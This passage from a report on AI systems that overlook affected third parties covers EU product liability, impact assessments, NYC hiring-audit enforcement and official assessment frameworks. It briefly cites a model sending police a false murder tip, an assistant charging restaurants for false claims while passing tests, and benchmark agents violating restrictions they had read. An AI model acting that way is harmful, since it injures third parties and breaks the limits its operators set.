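Discrimination law covers unequal treatment, while product liability law covers physical harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. (It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.)

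An injured person does not have to be the product's buyer or user to claim against its manufacturer. Suppose a warehouse sets its robots to move as fast as they can, and one of them hits and injures a visiting plumber. The plumber can claim against the manufacturer if the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how customers could foreseeably use it. The manufacturer cannot defend itself merely by showing that the robot followed the warehouse's settings.

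Some component makers can avoid liability because they followed instructions. Suppose a car company tells a supplier to make braking software that recognises only vehicles and people on foot, and the car then hits someone in a wheelchair. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the car company's design or instructions. Unlike the American defence, the directive has no exception for obvious dangers, but the victim can still claim from the car company. The supplier of a finished product cannot use this defence when a customer chooses bad settings.

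The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Few of the people in the earlier sections could claim under the directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used purely for work. According to its preamble, financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to justify a claim. These limits rule out the dairy, the restaurants that paid for other people's mistakes, the colleague whose scores appeared on a shared calendar and everyone a hiring filter rejected. A separate EU proposal would have helped people prove fault-based claims about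 AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### A proposal on developers' liability

In the United States, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and its wording may change or it may never become law.

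The bill's effect would depend on what "unintended" means. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly qualify, and so would the cancelled place on the gym's waiting list if, as Bird says, he never wanted it. But the grocer bought its software to cut orders at the last minute, so cutting the yoghurt order was an intended action, and only the dairy's loss was unintended. If the bill covers unintended actions but not the unintended results of intended ones, it would help people harmed by errors but leave out most of those harmed by systems that correctly followed instructions.

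### Which harms have a remedy

The dairy might have a stronger case under rules written for food suppliers. A 2019 EU directive on unfair trading practices bans large buyers from cancelling orders for perishable food from smaller suppliers with less than 30 days' notice. Suppliers with sales of up to €2 million a year have this protection only against buyers with sales above that figure. A supermarket chain using the grocer's software could therefore be breaking the law every week, but a corner shop would not.

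The table gives the most promising legal claim for some of the people described in earlier sections. Laws differ between countries, and several of these claims are untested in court.

| Who was harmed | Most promising route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The dairy with unsold jars | Rules on food supply | They cover only larger buyers |
| Residents of a street that an app fills with traffic | Asking the council to restrict traffic | No clear claim against the app |
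| Women who never saw a job advert | Indirect discrimination | They rarely know about the advert |
| Carers whom a gap filter rejected | Indirect sex discrimination, against the employer | Carers are not a protected group |
| Restaurants that paid for a courier's mistake | Contract law or a regulator | Each charge is too small to pursue |
| The gym member who lost first place | A complaint to the gym | Nobody told them what had happened |
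| People who received unwanted thank-you emails | Probably none | Anti-spam laws mostly cover advertising |

People are most likely to have a legal remedy if lawmakers have already considered their group. Parliaments have passed laws for women, disabled people and small food suppliers because those groups, or people acting for them, complained about their treatment. If both the operator and the legislature overlooked someone, that person has to rely on general negligence law, which rarely covers financial loss.

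When many employers reject the same applicants for the same reason, each employer can say that its own filter did little damage, and may be able to justify the filter. The applicants can address the combined effect only by suing a vendor that all the employers use, as Mobley has done. But if the employers wrote the shared rule themselves, Lin's spreadsheet example would protect the vendor, and the applicants would have to sue the employers one at a time.

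## How deployment reviews can find omitted stakeholders

People who sue over an AI system have already been harmed. Operators can look for omitted stakeholders before a system goes live, usually through an *impact assessment*, a structured review of whom the system may affect and how. Several governments now require such reviews for some systems. A reviewer who starts from the system's specification will tend to miss the same people its author missed.

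Take an invented delivery platform that is about to launch an assistant to handle refund claims, with rules much like the real ones described earlier. The assistant has four instructions:

- Answer every claim within two minutes.
- Refund claims under $20 without evidence. Above that, ask for a photo of the food or, if nothing came, of the doorstep.
- Charge the restaurant for missing or wrong items.
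- Save each claim with the order number.

The platform will judge the assistant by the share of claims it closes without staff, its customer ratings and the platform's own spending on refunds.

A reviewer working from these instructions would write a test for each line and run the assistant on simulated claims. The assistant could pass every test while charging restaurants for false claims, as in the imagined delivery-app version of τ-bench. The review would not show the restaurants' losses, even with ten times as many claims, because the platform's spending on refunds leaves out what restaurants pay.

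### Mapping everyone around the task

A reviewer can instead use value sensitive design by describing the task without the software, listing everyone who takes part in it or lives with the results, and asking what each of them stands to gain or lose. People who bear a risk without deciding about it are good people to start with, because Douglas and colleagues think that depending on whoever does decide leaves them open to domination.

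Delivering a meal takes a cook and a courier, and perhaps a receptionist who accepts the bag. The assistant's instructions never mention couriers, because the platform charges restaurants. But a customer who says the food never came is making a claim about the courier. The reviewer might also notice that some restaurants are run by one person, who cannot answer messages during the dinner rush. The platform could then instruct the assistant to tell the restaurant and the courier about any claim that concerns them, and to wait until the end of the next day before charging either of them or recording anything against them. Customers would still get their refunds within two minutes.

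A list of stakeholders could go on indefinitely, since the cook has a landlord and the landlord has a bank. The design question from the first section is a better way to decide where to stop than Friedman and colleagues' order of priority, which can leave out small groups. The landlord can come off the list because no sensible change to the assistant would be for the landlord's sake, while the lone cook stays on it if one extra instruction would help. A reviewer who has never worked in a kitchen may still remove someone without realising that a small change would have helped them.

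### Following each output

Tracing relies on records, so it can find people the reviewer would not have thought to put on a map. The reviewer lists everything the assistant produces and asks who receives each item, what they do with it and which records it changes. If another person or program reads one of those records, the reviewer asks the same questions again.

A reviewer can trace where each of the refund assistant's four outputs goes: a message, a refund, a charge and a saved claim. The message and the refund go only to the customer. The charge goes into the restaurant's accounts, and the reviewer might discover that another team uses these charges to calculate each restaurant's error rate, then moves any restaurant above 3% down the app's listings. One false claim in a month adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of a chain's branch with 1,000 orders, but 5 points to that of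 a new kitchen with 20 orders. The kitchen loses $12 on the claim and perhaps far more from its lower place in the app. The reviewer might also find that the saved claims feed the program that suspends couriers.

Neither effect appears in the assistant's instructions, and the people who wrote them may not have known about either. The platform could leave disputed claims out of both calculations and ignore error rates for restaurants with very few orders.

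Tracing needs help from every team that uses the data, which is hard to get in a large company and even harder when another firm uses the data next. It also follows only what the system does, so it misses people who needed the system to do something it didn't. Published trials of tracing are hard to find, and the case for it is mainly theoretical.

### Asking the people affected

A courier could tell the reviewer facts that are in nobody's records, such as that guards at a certain office tower make couriers leave food at the front desk, where other people take it. The platform's records show only a run of undelivered meals, most of them assigned to one courier. Once the platform knows about the desk, it can stop counting missing-meal claims from that building against couriers and ask customers there to meet the courier outside.

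The platform may well ask the wrong people, though. A restaurant association is easy to consult, but its members may be mostly chains. Choosing restaurants at random is fairer but can easily miss a small group. If 2% of restaurants are one-person kitchens, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). The platform could reserve places for these kitchens, but only if someone had already thought of them.

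The platform would do better to choose whom to consult by how much the assistant would affect them. It can run the assistant on last month's claims without acting on its decisions, work out which restaurants and couriers would have lost the largest share of their income, and invite them. This works even if nobody knows beforehand what they have in common. The platform should also pay them, since couriers can't make deliveries while they attend a consultation. This method still won't reach people who have no dealings with the platform.

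### Showing reviewers examples of harm

Reviewers can also ask a language model to suggest whom a system might hurt. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this with a grid. Each row is a stakeholder, and each column is a way the AI might go wrong, such as rejecting someone it should have accepted. The tool turns each cell into the start of a short story about "you", and a crowd worker or a language model completes it by describing the harm. In the paper's hiring example, the rows included other applicants, future applicants and the applicant's family.

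The grid's columns make it a poor way to find harm from correct compliance. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that AHA! looks for harms from problematic AI behaviour and that intended uses can cause harm too. A reviewer could fix this by adding a column for a system that works exactly as specified. In the refund case, combining that column with a row for other customers helps identify someone the earlier methods missed. If one customer received the wrong bag, another probably received the first customer's order. The assistant refunds the customer who complained and closes the claim, but nobody warns the other customer, who may have a nut allergy. An employee who phoned the restaurant about the mistake might have realised this. The platform could have the assistant alert the restaurant and the other customer whenever somebody reports a wrong order.

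*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts similar help inside the software people use to write prompts. It shows news reports of related incidents and an editable branching diagram of possible uses, stakeholders and harms. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) gave AI help to whole teams. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested three existing forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's council of chief information officers.

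| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 98 crowd workers and the model GPT-3; interviews with 9 specialists | Workers alone, GPT-3 alone, and both together | For hiring, about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder from both together, against 11 from either alone; all 9 specialists saw harms they thought they would have missed |
| Johnson and Heidari | 38 students in teams | Before and after filling in one of the three forms | Many new concerns matched the questions on the form |
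| Wang and colleagues | 42 people who build AI applications by writing prompts | Random assignment to Farsight, a simpler version or a standard written guide | Afterwards, people working unaided named 2.4 more harms (Farsight), 3.0 more (simpler version) or 0.1 fewer (guide) |
| Govers and colleagues | 54 people in ten workshops | Teams with and without AI help | 96 risks against 80 for a chatbot companion; 46 against 42 for a system that allocates kidneys |

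All four studies measured the harms or concerns that people listed. None followed a real system after launch to find out whether the review had prevented any harm.

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. In the Farsight study, seven raters judged the harms people named after using the tool to be no more likely or severe than those they named before. But the raters barely agreed with one another (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings are poor evidence either way.

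After using the full version of Farsight, more participants deliberately considered people who did not use the application, and more considered knock-on harms, a category that included harms from an application working as expected. The simpler version, which showed only one direct stakeholder for each use, had less effect on both. Each group had only 14 people. Participants also disagreed about whether to count harms to non-users, such as pupils who feel left behind because they don't have an AI maths tutor.

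Govers and colleagues found that the benefit of AI assistance depended on the subject. Raters scored the risks that AI-assisted teams identified as more plausible and severe for the chatbot, but not for the kidney system, which few people know much about. The risks people thought of themselves tended to be broader and longer-term, while the AI mostly suggested problems with the model's capabilities. AHA!'s grid has the same bias towards errors. A refund assistant probably falls between the two cases, because nearly all reviewers have ordered a meal but few have run a kitchen.

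The wording of a form matters too. After the exercise, five students listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who used the US form mentioned children, and only that form had a question about them. Before the exercise, no student had listed effects on people who wouldn't use the product, but afterwards several did, for instance people who might lose their jobs to it. Every group in Johnson and Heidari's study used a form, so discussion alone may have produced some of these changes. Each team in their role-play also had someone to speak for users, but no one to speak for people who wouldn't use the product.

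Other tools start from harms that have already happened. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called BLIP, which extracts undesirable consequences of technology from online articles and sorts them. Such a tool can find only harms that someone has written about, and harm from AI systems that followed their instructions correctly often goes unreported.

### Keeping a review from becoming paperwork

A generated list can make a review less thoughtful. One specialist who tried AHA! wondered whether teams would just copy its output into their forms. Others pointed out that somebody would have to read and sort all the suggestions, which might replace the hard job of imagining harms with another. In the workshops run by Govers and colleagues, a participant said that people short of time became "less critical of what the tool said".

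*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studies how to engage developers who see responsible AI (RAI) as somebody else's concern. It describes templates and frameworks as already abundant, so another template is unlikely to win those developers over.

A review can include a simple safeguard by requiring every entry to end in either a change to the specification or a written reason for leaving it alone. If the platform decides that the lone cook's losses are acceptable, it has to record that decision with a date. The record would also give investigators evidence they usually lack when trying to tell an oversight from a trade-off. Any new instruction then needs its own test, since the agents in BARC-Bench often opened a record containing a restriction and violated the restriction anyway.

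The people who wrote the specification should not make the final decision on whether a reason is good enough. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument that impact assessments work only if the impacts they record are close to the harms people suffer, and if some outside forum can compel the developer to make changes. Without such a forum, the review could describe the couriers' interests in detail while the assistant's instructions still omitted them.

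### Staged release and complaints from non-users

The review will still have missed some people when the assistant goes live. The platform can limit the harm by launching in one city first, as long as the people affected can report problems. For example, when a meal doesn't arrive, the assistant asks the customer for a photo of the doorstep, and in a block of flats that photo may show the neighbour's door, name and parcels. A neighbour who objects has no account through which to complain. They need a public contact address that works without an account or order number and reaches someone with the authority to change the assistant's instructions. One complaint could be enough for the platform to ask customers to photograph only their own door.

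The trial also has to be large enough, because a month without complaints in one city is weak evidence that the assistant is harmless. If one claim in 500 harms somebody nobody considered, a trial with 1,000 claims has an 86% chance of including at least one such case. If only one in ten of those people complains, the chance of receiving a complaint from any of them is only 18%, and the platform would need about 15,000 claims to raise it to 95%. The platform could improve its chance of finding these cases by contacting a random sample of the restaurants and couriers involved.

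The cases in earlier sections suggest that a complaint channel helps only if the operator acts on the complaints. Sage changed its agents' instructions within about a day of the complaints about thank-you emails, whereas contacting Waze achieved little for Fremont until the city banned the turns. Neither case was a controlled trial, but both show how the operator responded to complaints, which none of the studies of reviewers show.

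### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried making reviews compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notices to applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish the results.

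The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

The law defines the groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and doesn't require figures for age, disability or caring responsibilities. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met while building software for these audits. An audit of the career-gap filter described earlier would report a reassuring 0.89 for women, even though the filter had rejected every applicant with a long gap. A plain filter like this would probably not need an audit, however, because the city's rules cover only tools that use machine learning or similar techniques.

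Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since small numbers give unreliable rates. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that published audits omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The statistical reason is sound, but an operator then has to find out about small groups in some other way, such as by talking to them.

For the same study, 155 students searched employers' websites for up to half an hour each, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers,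 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not reflect employers of, say, warehouse staff. A wider search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 audit reports by November 2024.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the 0.8 threshold in the federal guidelines. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

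Employers may well prefer not to know what an audit would find. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, whereas a bad audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law also doesn't require employers to fix what an audit finds. Lawmakers could promise not to use an audit against the employer that commissioned it, but rejected applicants would then lose some of the little evidence they have. A higher penalty for having no audit would avoid that problem, but only if someone checked whether employers had done one.

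New York City has not checked very well whether employers follow its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% were sent to the wrong place. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says there were 12 test calls and that the city had received two complaints in two years. If nine of 12 calls never reached the right office, we can infer almost nothing from two complaints about how many applicants had a grievance.

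The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study should come closer to measuring harm than a count of published audits, although the law's title mentions only employees, not rejected applicants.

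### What official assessments ask about non-users

New York's law tells employers which groups to count. Three broader instruments leave that to the assessor.

| | EU AI Act, Article 27 | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | ISO/IEC 42005:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to use it | For high-risk AI: public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance | Federal departments that automate decisions | Nobody, because this international standard is voluntary guidance |
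| What it asks about affected people | Which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms each may suffer | How the decision affects people's and communities' rights, health and economic interests | How the system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society |
| What happens to the result | The operator notifies a regulator | The department publishes it | The organisation decides |

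None of these reviews covers only users. The EU's version, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, is the most useful for finding omitted stakeholders because it links each group to a specific harm and requires a plan for handling complaints. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the rules for the relevant systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

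Even then, the delivery platform could ignore the assessment, since a private delivery company is neither a public service nor a lender. The assessment also concerns people's rights, so an incorporated restaurant might not count, although its owner would. Canada's rules mention the economic interests of entities as well as individuals, which would suit a small restaurant better, but they bind only the federal government.

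The EU act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups but doesn't require it. In Canada, a department earns points for consulting people outside it, whether or not their answers change anything. If it earns enough points for this and similar precautions, it can take 15% off its impact score.

A thorough assessment is also expensive. Skoric (2024) notes that the Dutch government's assessment requires in-depth research, fieldwork and expert advice, and examines whether AI could reduce that effort in the early stages. A large platform can afford this work more easily than a corner shop can. Both can use ISO/IEC 42005, but it is voluntary, so an operator who would rather not hear from couriers or suppliers can choose not to use it.
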